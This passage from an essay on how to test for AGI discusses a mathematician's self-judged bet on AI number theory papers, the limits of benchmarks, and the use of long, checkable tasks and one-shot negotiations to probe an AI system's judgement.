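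An opponent can also act as the judge. In March 2025, Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at three to one, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Litt would judge the quality himself. He conceded in August 2026, before any AI had met the criterion, explaining in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that he expected one to do so very soon. His concession is more persuasive than praise from a company because it lost him money and a public argument. But it depended on his honesty, and few people would design a test for AGI that relied on the loser to admit defeat.

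The strongest objection to a demonstration without a jury is that it leaves out whatever programs can't score. The test becomes easier to check but less general, and the company can still announce its system as general. Epoch AI compares this to searching under a streetlight, because researchers have mostly tracked what benchmarks can easily measure. It proposes giving up some rigour and regularly trying AI on tasks that people do at work, as it did when it graded models by hand on its own research.

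The best reply is to choose long tasks with results that a program can check. To build software that passes hidden tests after three months of changing requirements, a system has to set priorities, write clearly to the people involved and know when to abandon a bad plan. A system that lacked these abilities would usually fail, so the test covers taste and judgement without anyone having to score them.

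Litt's experience limits this reply. He once assumed that an AI able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, but he no longer does. He says that models do high-quality work on only a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do, and that their superhuman abilities can make up for human skills they lack. A system might likewise finish the three-month project by trying thousands of plans, without the judgement to pick a good one. That would still satisfy a criterion based only on results. To test judgement as well, the examiner also needs tasks where trying everything is impossible, such as a negotiation that the system can enter only once. A program can record the price agreed, but finding out whether the other negotiators would deal with the system again requires asking them.
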